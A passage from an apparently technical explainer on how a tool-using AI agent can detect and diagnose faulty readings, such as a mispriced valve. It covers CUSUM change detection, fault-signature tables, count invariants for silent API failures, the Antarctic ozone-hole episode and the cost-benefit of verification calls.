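An agent that checks a price every day can use the whole series, which is the only way to notice some changes. Say the valve's price normally varies around €40 with a standard deviation of €1, and the feed begins to include a handling charge of €1.50. A price of €41.50 is unremarkable on any one day, so an agent that judges each reading separately could miss the charge for months.

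The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a rule for adding up small deviations, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the version for upward shifts as

*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + (*x*ₙ − μ) − *k*)

where *x*ₙ is the new reading, μ is the usual value and *k* is an allowance. The total starts at zero, and the rule raises an alarm when it exceeds a limit *h*. While nothing has changed, the allowance pulls the total down. The reset to zero stops a long quiet period from building up a negative total that would cancel out later evidence. The best allowance is half the size of the shift one wants to catch, and a second total, built the same way, watches for downward shifts.

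Here is an invented run with an allowance of €0.50 and a limit of €5. The handling charge starts with the fifth reading.

| Reading | Price | Price minus €40.50 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €40.30 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | €39.20 | −1.30 | 0 |
| 3 | €40.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | €39.70 | −0.80 | 0 |
| 5 | €41.60 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 6 | €40.80 | 0.30 | 1.40 |
| 7 | €42.10 | 1.60 | 3.00 |
| 8 | €41.20 | 0.70 | 3.70 |
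| 9 | €41.90 | 1.40 | 5.10 |

The alarm comes at the ninth reading, although no price was much more than two standard deviations above normal. The total was last at zero after the fourth reading, which roughly dates the change. The average price since then is €41.52, close to the true new level of €41.50.

The limit sets the balance between the two errors, as the cut-off did for single readings. With a series, we measure both in time, as the average number of readings before a false alarm when nothing has changed and the average number needed to detect a change that has happened. The limits below are from a table that Bourazas reproduces, and the delays follow from an approximation in the same course. They apply to upward shifts of one standard deviation, with an allowance of half a standard deviation.

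| Limit, in standard deviations | Readings before a false alarm | Readings to detect the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 50 | 4.9 |
| 2.8 | 100 | 6.1 |
| 3.5 | 200 | 7.4 |
| 4.4 | 500 | 9.1 |
| 5.1 | 1,000 | 10.5 |

This is a much better bargain than the one for single readings. False alarms become 20 times rarer, and the delay only roughly doubles. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, worked out the general relationship. If γ is the required average time before a false alarm, then for large γ the smallest possible worst-case delay is approximately

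log γ / *I*

where *I* is the average amount of evidence for the change, as a log likelihood ratio, that one reading supplies after the change. For a shift of one standard deviation in a bell curve, *I* is 0.5. Doubling γ should then add log 2 / 0.5, or about 1.4 readings, which agrees with the last step in the table.

Lorden showed that Page's rule achieves this smallest delay as γ grows. The review *Beyond boundaries* (2024) describes this as the first optimality result for the worst-case problem. Later work proved that the rule is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) points out that the measure is pessimistic because it assumes the least helpful possible readings before the change.

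Adding up readings has no advantage for large jumps. The online textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares a two-sided CUSUM with a rule that reacts only to a single reading more than three standard deviations from normal. For a shift of one standard deviation, the CUSUM needs 10.4 readings on average and the single-reading rule needs 43.9. For a shift of three, the CUSUM needs 2.6 and the single-reading rule needs 2.0, so an agent doesn't need a CUSUM to notice a reading as extreme as €400. People often run both.

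The false-alarm times also assume that readings are independent, but prices usually aren't, because today's price tends to be close to yesterday's. Bourazas gives an example in which a moderate correlation of this kind (a coefficient of 0.5) cuts the average time before a false alarm from 200 readings to 38. The standard remedy is to predict each reading from the previous ones and apply the CUSUM to the prediction errors.

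More evidence per reading shortens the delay in detecting a fault without adding false alarms. Rajagopal, Nguyen and colleagues (2010), in *Simultaneous Sequential Detection of Multiple Interacting Faults*, study sensors that fail but go on reporting plausible values. Comparing these sensors with their neighbours helps to detect the failure. In their formula, the delay is inversely proportional to the sum of the information from the sensor's own record and the information from the comparison. Adding a comparison that is as informative as the sensor's own record therefore cuts the delay by about half.

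A disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one has failed. Rajagopal and colleagues proved that the obvious method, which computes the probability of a failure from all the data together, is no faster in the limit than ignoring the neighbouring sensor. In their own method, a sensor that classifies itself as faulty signals this to its neighbour, which then stops using the comparison. An agent that compares two price services must likewise decide which to believe when they disagree.

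### Naming the cause

CUSUM shows that something has changed, but the agent still has to work out what. Statisticians call the combined task of detecting a change and identifying it sequential change diagnosis. Dayanik, Goulding and Poor (2007), in *Bayesian sequential change diagnosis*, give the example of a factory with several processing machines. When one breaks, product quality changes in a way that depends on the machine. Making bad products and taking every machine apart are both expensive, so the factory wants to stop soon and know which machine to open. These aims conflict because testing more products before stopping makes the diagnosis more reliable.

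In their model, readings follow one distribution, *f*₀, until an unknown moment, and one of several others, *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, afterwards. The observer keeps a probability π₀ that nothing has changed yet and a probability πᵢ for each cause. When a new reading *x* arrives, the weights become

no change yet: (1 − *p*) π₀ *f*₀(*x*)

cause *i*: (πᵢ + π₀ *p* νᵢ) *fᵢ*(*x*)

where *p* is the chance that a change happens at any given step and νᵢ is the chance that it is of type *i*. Dividing by the total gives the new probabilities. This is Bayes' rule again, with an extra term for a change that began just before the latest reading.

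The observer incurs a penalty for each period of delay after the change, for a false alarm, and for naming the wrong cause. The last penalty can differ for every pair of causes. Dayanik and colleagues proved that the best strategy is to compare, after each reading, the expected penalty of stopping now with that of taking at least one more reading. In one of their examples, the penalty is 16 for mistaking cause 1 for cause 2 and 4 for the reverse. An observer who stops when a change is certain should therefore name cause 2 only if it is more than four times as likely as cause 1. The same reasoning applies to the 5.7% threshold.

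With this method, we can include the box of ten in the valve example again. The table uses the earlier probabilities, from when all three causes were possible. We assume that a shortage of nine valves costs €300 and that surplus valves are worth nothing.

| What happened | Probability | Take €400 as the price of one valve | Take €400 as the price of a box | Discard €400 and keep €40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
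| The price rose | 2% | €0 | €640 | €5,000 |
| The feed now quotes boxes | 54% | €300 | €0 | €3,600 |
| A decimal point slipped | 43% | €300 | €300 | €0 |
| Expected cost | | €293 | €144 | €2,065 |

Discarding the reading was the better choice when there were only two causes, but it is now by far the worst, because it gives the agent a 54% chance of ending up with ninety valves it doesn't need. A threshold on the probability of a real price rise works only if the remaining causes call for the same response, and a changed source and a malfunction often call for different ones.

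The agent could also wait a day and check again. Suppose a real rise or a switch to boxes would still show €400 tomorrow, while a momentary decimal slip would repeat only one time in ten. If tomorrow's reading is €40, the agent knows that the decimal point slipped and can order safely. If it is €400 again, the probability of a slip drops from 43% to 7%, the probability of a switch to boxes rises to 89%, and treating the price as a box price has an expected cost of €44. The probability of seeing €400 again is 61%, so the expected cost after waiting is about €27. Waiting saves €117, so the agent should wait if a day's delay costs less than that.

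The slip might instead come from a bug that stays until someone fixes it. This is quite possible, since some of Wu's silent failures lasted for weeks. All three causes would then predict €400 tomorrow, so the probabilities wouldn't change, and the agent would lose a day and learn nothing. Even with the momentary slip, waiting didn't help distinguish a switch to boxes from a real rise, because their odds were 25 to 1 both before and after the second reading.

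Nikiforov's 1995 paper *A generalized change detection problem* extended Lorden's result from detecting a change to identifying its type. In a later summary of the theory, Nikiforov, in *Optimal Sequential Change Detection and Isolation*, gives an approximate lower limit for the average delay, taken at its worst over all causes and starting times:

max( log γ / ρ_d , log(1/β) / ρ_i )

Here γ is again the average time before a false alarm, and β is the highest acceptable probability of naming the wrong cause. ρ_d is the amount of evidence one reading supplies that a change has happened, for the type of change hardest to detect. ρ_i is the amount of evidence one reading supplies for one cause over another, for the pair hardest to tell apart. The delay is determined by whichever takes longer, detecting the change or identifying its cause.

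Suppose one fault adds €1.00 to the valve's price and another adds €1.20, with the usual standard deviation of €1. If the agent accepts one false alarm in 1,000 readings and a 1% chance of naming the wrong fault, the formula gives about 14 readings for detection and 230 for identification. The formula is only a rough guide at this scale (the CUSUM table gives 10.5 readings for a similar case), but identification does take many more readings, because each one provides only 1/25 as much evidence about which fault it is as about whether there is one.

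These methods can also be harder to run than the simple CUSUM. One approach keeps a separate running total for each possible cause and raises an alarm when any total passes its limit. *Sequential Change Diagnosis Revisited and the Adaptive Matrix CuSum* (2022) describes diagnosis as significantly more complex than detection when nothing is known beforehand about when the change happens. Nikiforov found that the original 1995 criterion limits the chance of naming the wrong cause only for changes present from the first reading. The chance can be higher for later changes, so he proposed the version above.

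If two causes produce the same readings for as long as they last, ρ_i is zero and no amount of waiting is enough.

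## Checks that separate the causes

When more readings of the same kind can't distinguish two causes, the agent needs a different kind of check. It could write to the supplier, look up a price it already knows or search for news about the foundry. Each check helps only if its expected result differs between the possible causes. Engineers who diagnose machine faults list these expected results in a table of fault signatures, and the same kind of table works for tool readings.

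### Fault signatures

The simplest way to monitor a machine is to check that each measurement stays within limits. Isermann, in *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, points out that this usually isn't enough to diagnose a fault. A high engine temperature reading may come from a leak, a broken fan or a bad thermometer. To narrow down the cause, engineers compare measurements that ought to agree. Lou, Willsky and Verghese (1983), in *Optimally Robust Redundancy Relations for Failure Detection in Uncertain Systems*, hold that all failure detection relies on such redundancy, meaning relations among the measured variables.

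Cordier, Dague and colleagues explain the method in *A comparative analysis of AI and control theory approaches to model-based diagnosis*, using a small calculating machine. Multiplier M1 computes *a* × *c*, M2 computes *b* × *d* and M3 computes *c* × *e*. Adder A1 adds the products from M1 and M2 to give *f*, and A2 adds those from M2 and M3 to give *g*. An observer can see the inputs and the two sums, but not the products. If everything works, three relations hold. In the table, a 1 means a fault in that part breaks the relation.

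| Relation | A1 | A2 | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f* = *ac* + *bd* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *g* = *bd* + *ce* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *f* − *g* = *ac* − *ce* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each column is the signature of one fault. Suppose the inputs make every product 6, so that both sums should be 12, but the observer sees *f* = 10 and *g* = 12. The top and bottom relations fail and the middle one holds. This pattern matches both A1 and M1, whose columns are identical, so the observer would have to measure the output of M1 directly to tell them apart. If both sums had been 10, only M2 would match.

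The middle relation held, so, according to the table, M2 is not faulty. Cordier and colleagues call this step exoneration, and they point out that it assumes a faulty part always breaks every relation it belongs to and two faults never cancel. Without that assumption, M2 might have produced 4 instead of 6 while A2 added 2 too many, which also gives 10 and 12. Where a fault may or may not break a relation, they write X instead of 1. Passing that check then doesn't rule out the fault, though failing it can still point to the fault.

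The example also assumes that the gauges are accurate. A faulty gauge for *f* would violate the same two relations as a faulty A1. When two values disagree, the fault may lie in anything that went into the comparison, including the reference.

### A table for the valve

This method comes from hardware, but *Bridging Hardware and Software Diagnosis* finds that it has much in common with ways of locating faults in software. For the €400 valve, we need at least four columns, because checks give different results for a decimal point that slips once than for a bug that shifts the decimal point in every price.

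The example needs three more invented details. A contract fixes the price of a gasket from the same supplier at €12. A pump from another supplier costs about €900. Each reply from the price tool also lists the 20% sales tax and the price including tax.

| Check | The price rose | The feed now quotes boxes | A decimal point slipped once | A bug shifts every decimal point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the call | €400 | €400 | €40 | €400 |
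| Ask for a known value (the gasket) | €12 | €12, or €120 if gaskets are also in tens | €12 | €120 |
| Ask about an unrelated item (the pump) | About €900 | About €900 | About €900 | About €9,000 |
| Test an invariant (price plus tax equals total) | Holds | Holds | Breaks if only the price slipped | Holds |
| Consult an independent source (ask the sales desk what one valve costs) | €400 | €40 | €40 | €40 |
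| Look for effects of a real rise | Often present | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Read timestamps and change notices | Perhaps a new price date | Perhaps a notice about the unit | Nothing new | Perhaps a new tool version |

No single check separates all four causes. But if the agent repeats the call, asks the sales desk and looks up the pump, each cause produces a different combination of results. A real rise gives €400, €400 and €900, in that order. A switch to boxes gives €400, €40 and €900. A single slip gives €40, €40 and €900, and the bug gives €400, €40 and €9,000.

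The agent could still be wrong, because these columns cover only specific faults. A bug that affected only the valve's record would give €400, €40 and €900, the same figures as the switch to boxes. The more effects an agent assumes a malfunction could have, the fewer answers can rule it out. To separate the two remaining causes, the agent needs a question whose answer depends on which one is true. Here it could ask the sales desk how many valves the supplier sends for an order of one unit. The answer would be ten if the feed has switched to boxes and one if the valve's record is faulty.

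### Repeats and known answers

Repeating a call can expose a fault only if the fault has cleared by the second call. Dip and colleagues tested a crude version of this check, using a program that sent every call twice and kept the second reply. In a benchmark of multi-step tasks, this raised the share of tasks completed from 40% to 60% when the fault affected only the first call, but only from 26% to 27% when the fault lasted. On real research APIs that ignored a misnamed filter every time, about 90% of answers were wrong with or without the repeat.

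An agent should also repeat only calls that read data. In the same benchmark, sending every call twice repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run on average.

The gasket tests more of the tool. If its price comes back as €12, the tool can probably find a record and put the decimal point in the right place. But the supplier may have started pricing only its valves by the box, so a correct gasket price is weak evidence against a changed source. A similar valve would be a better test of whether the unit changed, since the supplier would probably have switched both valves at the same time. But its price is also more likely to have risen for the same reason as the first valve's, and then the agent would no longer know the right answer. A similar product with a price fixed by contract would avoid that problem, if the supplier has one.

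The agent can check the pump's price to see whether the jump extends beyond one item. If that price also appears ten times higher, one fault in the tool is a much better explanation than two separate tenfold rises. If the pump's price is normal, the agent can rule out a fault that affects every price, but not one that affects only this supplier.

### An invariant for counts

The tax check in the table has an obvious weakness. If a bug multiplies every figure by ten, €400 plus €80 still makes €480. Tools that count records allow a more searching test, which Dip and colleagues built into a harness. The number of records that match both A and B, plus the number that match A but not B, must equal the number that match A:

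N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose the true counts are 30, 90 and 120. The identity holds because 30 + 90 = 120. If the service ignores the filter for B, it returns 120 for all three queries, and the identity fails because 120 + 120 = 240.

The agent needs the extra queries because a count of 120 looks normal. When Dip and colleagues applied Panthi and Abdelfattah's learned detector, it raised an alarm in 3.5% of runs with a silent fault and 6.2% of runs without one. Since the alarm was no more common in runs with a fault, it gives the agent no reason to doubt a wrong count.

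The harness also has to test each condition in turn. Say the catalogue contains 400 records, 100 of which match B, and the service ignores A. The query for A and B returns 100, the query for A and not B returns 300, and the query for A returns 400. The first two counts add up to the third even though all three are wrong. Swapping the roles of A and B exposes the fault, since the harness then compares 100 + 100 with 100. In Dip and colleagues' tests, checking only the last condition caught 88% of faulty results, while checking every condition caught 97%, using two extra queries per condition.

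### What the research APIs did

Dip and colleagues also tested 15 public research APIs for silent failures. They sent each one an unfiltered query, a correctly filtered query and two or three queries with plausible but wrong filter names. Ten ignored at least one wrong name and returned the unfiltered count with a success code. The other five rejected the wrong names with an error.

| Service | Count returned | Correct count | Times too large |
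|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL (molecules with biological effects) | 2,921,148 | 4,225 | 691 |
| UniProtKB (proteins) | 55,460 | 666 | 83 |
| NCBI gene (genes) | 37,885 | 1,567 | 24 |
| iNaturalist (sightings of plants and animals) | 18,185 | 11,212 | 1.6 |

A smaller error can be more dangerous than a larger one because it is harder to notice. A biologist might balk at three million molecules, but few people would notice that a count of sightings was 1.6 times too high.

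The survey found two other kinds of silent failure. When a request asked for more records per page than the service allowed, 6 of the 14 services where this could be tested returned fewer records without an error. Three services dropped a filter when its value contained a typing error, such as a bad date. In all, 11 of the 15 services failed silently in at least one way. The researchers made these mistakes deliberately, so the survey shows how services respond to errors, not how often agents make them.

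A value swap is a simpler test for ignored filters. The harness repeats the query with a different value for the filter, and if the count stays the same, the service has probably ignored the filter. This test caught 26 of the 28 ignored filter names. The valve agent could run a similar test with other article numbers. If the tool returns €400 for every product, it is ignoring the article number.

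The swap can fail when the database is live. In a separate test with wrongly formatted dates, the service ignored the date, but four wrong answers still passed. The data had changed between the request and the check, and the slightly different total made it look as if the filter had worked.

### Faults that keep the sum right

The count identity shows that the service has divided the records matching A into two groups without losing or repeating any, but not that each record is in the right group. Suppose an agent asks for records from "batch_1", and the service returns every batch whose name starts with those characters, including "batch_10". The agent gets 45 records instead of the correct 30, and the count outside the batch falls from 90 to 75, so the sum is still 120.

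Matching on word stems can have the same effect. Dip and colleagues tried it on 36 counting tasks, and the check flagged none of them, although 32 of the counts were wrong. A service that counts some records twice may also pass. If it doubles every count in the example, the identity still holds, since 60 + 180 = 240. In their tests of double counting, all 36 results were wrong and the check caught only 15.

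They also built a service that inflated every filtered count and adjusted its other answers to keep the sum correct. Testing every condition caught 2.8% of its false counts. When all of a tool's answers fit the same false picture, only an outside source can reveal the error.

For the same reason, checking the identity won't reveal most changed sources. If a database redefines "tumour sample" to include benign growths, every record still either meets the new definition or doesn't, so the identity holds. The check also misses badly chosen questions. Dip and colleagues replayed the last queries behind 60 wrong answers from agents using real APIs, and the check would have caught 8. In 14 cases the agent had left out a condition, and in 38 it had asked a different but self-consistent question.

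The identity can fail even when the count being checked is correct. If the service ignores the word "not", the query for A and not B also returns 30, so the check compares 30 + 30 with 120, even though the count for A and B is correct. Blank fields can also break the identity. If 5 of the 120 records have no value for B and match neither B nor its opposite, the two counts are 30 and 85, which add up to 115. Records that arrive between the queries can also change the sum. The identity held on all 25 live queries the researchers tried, but they acknowledge that this is a small sample.

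Many readings have no such invariant. Dip and colleagues classified 84 operations from the documentation of 13 public APIs. All 43 searches and lists allowed some exact check, but only 5 of the 16 lookups by identifier did. Finding a valve by its article number is a lookup by identifier, so the purchasing agent will often need evidence from elsewhere.

### Sources that share their data

A second source is a useful check only if it is unlikely to repeat the first one's errors. Two price services may copy from the same feed, in which case both will show the same misplaced decimal point. Even the sales desk may repeat an error if it is in the supplier's own database, because the salesperson may be reading €400 from a screen.

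A small chance of shared data greatly reduces the value of agreement. Suppose a second service also shows €400, and leave the box of ten aside. Let *s* be the chance that the second service would copy the error, and *q* the chance that it would make the same error independently. If a real rise is certain to appear in both services, then agreement favours a real rise over a slip by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*)

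We assumed earlier that a tenfold slip has a probability of 0.0004 per reading, and we can use that value for *q*. Under the same assumptions, a slip is 20 times as likely as a real rise before any check.

| Chance of shared data | Factor in favour of a real rise | Odds of a real rise against a slip, after agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,500 | 125 to 1 |
| 1% | 96 | 5 to 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 1 to 2 |
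| 50% | 2 | 1 to 10 |

If the two services were completely independent, their agreement would settle the matter, but with a 10% chance that they share data, a slip is still twice as likely as a real rise. If *s* is the chance of shared data, agreement can multiply the odds of a real rise by at most 1/*s*, however reliable the second service is. Consulting a third service that copies the same feed doesn't raise that limit. The agent learns more from a source that gets its information in a different way, such as a recent invoice.

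Shared data is less of a problem when the sources disagree. If the second service shows €40, it evidently did not copy the €400. Its price could still be out of date, so the agent should check when each price was recorded.

### Effects, dates and notices

A real change usually affects other things too. At the turtle nests that Gupchup and colleagues studied, rain made soil moisture jump and also disturbed the usual daily temperature pattern inside the sensor boxes, where the temperature tended to drop before, during and after a shower. A faulty moisture sensor should not cool the box. The two measurements respond to rain through different physical processes, so together they are better evidence than two moisture readings from the same sensor.

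If the foundry has closed, other valves with the same body should become scarce, and rival suppliers may raise their prices. The agent should decide what it expects to find before it searches. A news story about metal prices rising by 5% is easy to find in most years and doesn't explain a tenfold increase. Finding nothing is only weak evidence of a malfunction, because the effects may take weeks to appear and a supplier can raise a price for reasons that leave no trace elsewhere.

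Timestamps are most useful for detecting stale copies. If the valve now costs €400 but the tool returns last month's price of €40, repeating the call gives €40 again, the tax adds up and the gasket still costs €12, so none of those checks reveals the error. A date on the price would reveal it if the date records when the supplier set the price. Some tools report only when they sent the reply, which is recent even when the data are old. In the Cursor case, the old files had no indication of their age.

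A change notice can confirm that a source has changed, but many changes come without one. Suppose suppliers announce 60% of switches to box prices, and the agent finds no announcement. Because only 40% of switches go unannounced, the odds of a switch versus a slip fall to 40% of their earlier value, from 1.25:1 to 0.5:1. A slip is now the more likely cause, though neither is ruled out. If suppliers announced only 10% of switches, finding no announcement would hardly change the odds.

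### The Antarctic ozone hole

In 1984, NASA scientists had to decide whether extremely low ozone readings over Antarctica were real. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) gives NASA's account, which is rather different from the common story that NASA's software had discarded the data and nobody noticed until British researchers reported the ozone hole in May 1985.

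The readings came from two instruments on the Nimbus-7 satellite, TOMS and SBUV. The software used 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height to convert measurements of ultraviolet light into ozone amounts. Their total ozone ranged from 200 to 650 Dobson units, the usual measure of ozone overhead. The software couldn't reliably process readings far outside this range, so it flagged them. Data processing was about nine months behind, so the readings for September and October 1983 didn't reach the software until June 1984. It then rejected a large amount of the data over Antarctica.

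The software excluded the low readings at first, but Bhartia and McPeters write that the team found the problem within hours and analysed it within days. NASA still had the original measurements. The team extended the standard profiles below 200 units, reprocessed the data and mapped the hole as it had been on 1 October 1983.

RealClimate (2017) gives a similar account, although it dates the processing to August 1984. It relies on statements from Bhartia and McPeters, so the two accounts are little more than one source on what the team noticed. Kleespies, in *Discovering the ozone hole*, recalls making a plot that gave an earlier warning. It showed the places where ozone processing failed in 1978, which were mostly over the Antarctic. One recognised type of failure was a value below about 200 units. Senior scientists discussed the plot for most of an hour without resolving it.

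In 1984 the team first suspected the satellite, which was well past its one-year design life, but soon ruled out a malfunction. According to RealClimate, the readings were normal outside the polar vortex, the ring of winds isolating the air over Antarctica. These normal readings made a general instrument fault unlikely, but they didn't prove that the software worked at very low ozone levels. Agreement between TOMS and SBUV didn't prove it either, because both depended on the same standard profiles.

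The team therefore looked for ground measurements and found some in the public archive from the South Pole station, which the scientists knew as a reliable reference. The station reported about 300 units for October 1983, which was normal for the place and roughly twice the satellite values. The ground readings were wrong, presumably because of an operator error, and the scientists responsible for them later retracted them. At the time, though, the satellite seemed to be wrong, because it was ageing and its unusual readings disagreed with normal ones from a trusted station.

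The British had better ground data from their station at Halley Bay, but they did not send it to the archive. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the British researchers, had written to a NASA centre in October 1983, reporting values of around 200 units and asking whether satellites could confirm them. The centre did not manage the satellite instruments, and Bhartia and McPeters found no record that anyone passed the question to the people who did. They couldn't have answered anyway, since they hadn't yet processed the data.

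In October 1984, the next Antarctic spring, the NASA team received new readings directly from the South Pole station. This time they matched the satellite's, which settled the matter for the team. It submitted a summary of its results to a conference that December, five months before the British paper appeared. The British measurements from Halley Bay then confirmed the loss at a different station, and the satellite maps showed that the loss extended across the continent.

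## When a verification call is worth its cost

NASA's scientists could wait four months for the next Antarctic spring to settle their question, but a purchasing agent with an order to place usually can't wait that long, so it has to decide how much effort to spend checking the €400 price. A verification call is an extra tool call that an agent makes only to test an earlier reading. Every such call takes effort, but the agent benefits only if the result changes what it does.

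### What a check can save

In 1966 the decision analyst Ronald Howard showed how to put a price on information. The value of a check is the expected loss of acting now minus the expected loss of acting after the check. Either way, the agent chooses the response with the lowest expected loss. For responses *a* and possible results *r*,

value = minₐ E[loss(*a*)] − Σᵣ P(*r*) · minₐ E[loss(*a*) | *r*]

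If we set aside the box of ten for now and suppose that the price tool malfunctions in 1.8% of readings instead of 0.8%, the probability that the €400 price is real falls from 4.8% to 2.2%. As before, missed drift costs €5,000 and a false alarm costs €300. Dismissing the reading has an expected loss of 0.022 × €5,000 = €110, and believing it has an expected loss of 0.978 × €300 = €293. Without a check, the agent should dismiss the reading.

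Now suppose the agent can look at the supplier's own product page, which shows the right price 95% of the time, whether or not the price has risen. If the page shows €400, the probability of a real rise increases to 30%. That is well above the 5.7% threshold, so the agent should buy from the rival. If the page shows €40, the agent should dismiss the reading.

| True price | Page shows | Probability | Agent's response | Loss | Share of expected loss |
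|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €400 | €400 | 2.1% | Believes the reading | €0 | €0 |
| €400 | €40 | 0.1% | Dismisses it | €5,000 | €5.50 |
| €40 | €400 | 4.9% | Believes it | €300 | €14.67 |
| €40 | €40 | 92.9% | Dismisses it | €0 | €0 |

The expected loss drops from €110 to about €20, so the agent should be willing to pay up to about €90 to see the page. All of that value comes from the 7% of cases in which the page doesn't show €40, because in the other 93% the agent does what it would have done anyway.

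Checking the same page is worth nothing if no result could change the order. Suppose a fixed-price contract lowers the probability of a real rise to 0.2%. Even if the page shows €400, that probability rises only to 3.7%, still below the threshold, so the agent dismisses the reading whatever the page shows.

| Probability of a real rise | Best response without the page | Expected loss without the page | Expected loss with the page | Value of the page |
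|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Dismiss | €10 | €10 | €0 |
| 2.2% | Dismiss | €110 | €20 | €90 |
| 5.7% | Either | €283 | €28 | €255 |
| 20% | Believe | €240 | €62 | €178 |
| 60% | Believe | €120 | €120 | €0 |

The verification call is worth most at the threshold, where the agent is least sure what to do, rather than at 50%, where it is least sure what happened.

An unreliable source can also be worthless. At 2.2%, the agent changes its decision only if the evidence multiplies the odds of a real rise by at least about 2.7, and a source that is right 70% of the time multiplies them by only 2.3. Shared data also matters: if there is a 10% chance that the page copies an error in the price feed, the value of checking the page falls from €90 to about €62, and at a 50% chance it falls to zero.

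### Which check comes first

When several checks are available, the agent also has to choose their order. *Troubleshooting under Uncertainty* (Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse, 1994) studies this problem for printers, photocopier feeders, cars and gas turbines. Comparing every possible plan quickly becomes impractical, since the decision tree for just five components and three possible observations has nearly 340,000 endpoints.

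They start with two components, exactly one of which is broken. Repairing component 1 fixes the device with probability *p*₁ and costs *C*₁, and likewise for component 2. If the mechanic starts with component 1, the expected cost is *C*₁ + (1 − *p*₁)*C*₂. Starting with component 2 costs *C*₂ + (1 − *p*₂)*C*₁. The first plan is cheaper when

*p*₁ / *C*₁ > *p*₂ / *C*₂

so the mechanic should start with the component that has the higher probability per unit of cost. Heckerman and colleagues credit Kalagnanam and Henrion with extending this to any number of components in 1988. Breese and Heckerman (2013), in *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, give a version for components that the mechanic can inspect before repairing, with the cost of inspection in place of the cost of repair.

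This example applies the rule to the valve. All three causes are possible again, and the costs are invented. Each check confirms or rules out one cause.

| Cause | Probability | Check | Cost | Probability per euro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A decimal point slipped | 43% | Repeat the call | €1 | 0.43 |
| The feed now quotes boxes | 54% | Read the product page | €5 | 0.11 |
| The price rose | 2% | Phone the sales desk | €20 | 0.001 |

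The agent should repeat the call first, even though a switch to boxes is more likely. Following the table's order costs an average of €4.26, compared with €5.89 if the agent starts with the product page.

Heckerman and colleagues also include a "service call" to someone who is certain to solve the problem. The mechanic should make it when 1 divided by its cost is higher than every remaining ratio. If a human buyer always knows the answer and giving it takes €10 worth of their time, the agent should still repeat the tool call and read the page first, but then ask the buyer instead of phoning the sales desk.

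The rule assumes that the device is faulty at the start and that exactly one component is the cause. It also assumes that each inspection has a clear result, that its cost doesn't depend on what the mechanic has already done, and that the mechanic observes nothing else except whether a repair has worked. The valve example breaks the first assumption, because if the price really rose, nothing is faulty.

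The rule also ignores that some causes do more harm than others while the agent is looking for them. Suppose the rival is selling out, so that each hour the agent fails to recognise a real rise costs €1,000, while an hour's delay costs only €10 under either of the other two causes. If cause *i* does harm at a rate *wᵢ* and its check takes time *tᵢ*, comparing the two possible orders of any pair shows that the agent should run the checks in descending order of *pᵢwᵢ* / *tᵢ*. With one hour per check, the scores are 22 for a real rise, 5.4 for boxes and 4.3 for a slip, so the agent should check for a real rise first, even though its probability is only 2%. The expected loss from delay is then €46, compared with €79 if the agent leaves that check until last. Doctors use similar reasoning when they rule out a heart attack before considering a pulled muscle.

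Many checks don't test one particular component. Breese and Heckerman give the example of trying the radio or headlights when a car won't start, to see whether the electrical system works. They add the cost of such an observation to the expected cost of repair afterwards, averaged over the possible results. The observation is worthwhile if this total is lower than the expected cost of repair without it.

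Heckerman and colleagues call their version of this method myopic because it considers only one such observation at a time. It can therefore undervalue checks that are more useful together. With all three causes possible, the agent's best response without a check has an expected cost of €144. Asking the sales desk what one valve costs would save €14, and asking how many valves come in a unit would save €36. Asking both would save all €144, because the two answers together identify the cause. If each question cost €50, an agent that evaluated them separately would ask neither.

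### What checks cost

Published measurements of the cost of checking vary widely, partly because some checks use a language model and others don't. Panthi and Abdelfattah compared two kinds of check in 160 runs that cost $1.85 in total at list prices. Their contract-based warnings added 13 cents, or 7%, because an ordinary program, not a language model, compares each result with learned rules. A reviewer model that examined every tool call before the call ran added $9.24, or 498%, and helped less.

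Even the reviewer cost less than 6 cents per run. That is trivial compared with a €5,000 mistake, but it could be unaffordable for a service that answers millions of small questions. The percentage alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a check is worth making.

The highest figures come from *Sherlock* (2025), which reports that applying a single verifier to a single output can multiply the cost by up to 53.2 and the response time by up to 28.9. Verifying every step of a long task repeats this overhead each time, but verifying only the last step misses the chance to correct an error early. *Sherlock* therefore scores each verifier by its gain in accuracy minus a weighted cost, a simple form of Howard's calculation.

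A more expensive check isn't necessarily a better one. *HALLMARK* (2026) compares tools that test whether citations are real. Language models cost about a hundred times as much as rule-based tools, and versions that could look things up cost two to five times more than that, without a proportional gain. The model with the highest cost per entry had an average false-alarm rate, while one of the cheapest had the second-lowest. *HALLMARK* concludes that model-based checking is worth its cost mainly where faults are common or where a person reviews the flagged entries afterwards.

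Dip and colleagues measured calls, time and tokens, which are the small units of text that a model reads and writes. The figures below are averages for seven models on counting tasks with a silent fault.

| Who checks | Agent's tool calls | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.0 | 3,183 | 9.2 |
| The harness, using the count identity | 3.8 | 9,055 | 18.9 |
| A reviewer model, before each call | 1.9 | 9,276 | 25.0 |
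| The agent itself, using the count identity | 5.0 | 12,422 | 33.3 |
| A judge model, after each count | 3.2 | 6,287 | 47.2 |

The harness also sends its own queries, which the table leaves out. Checking every condition takes an average of 5.2 extra queries per count. Dip and colleagues also tested versions that use fewer queries.

| Conditions checked | Extra queries, correct count | Extra queries, faulty count | Faulty counts caught |
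|---|---|---|---|
| The last one | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88.0% |
| Two at random | 4.0 | 4.0 | 94.4% |
| All, stopping at the first failure | 5.2 | 2.3 | 97.2% |
| All | 5.2 | 5.2 | 97.2% |

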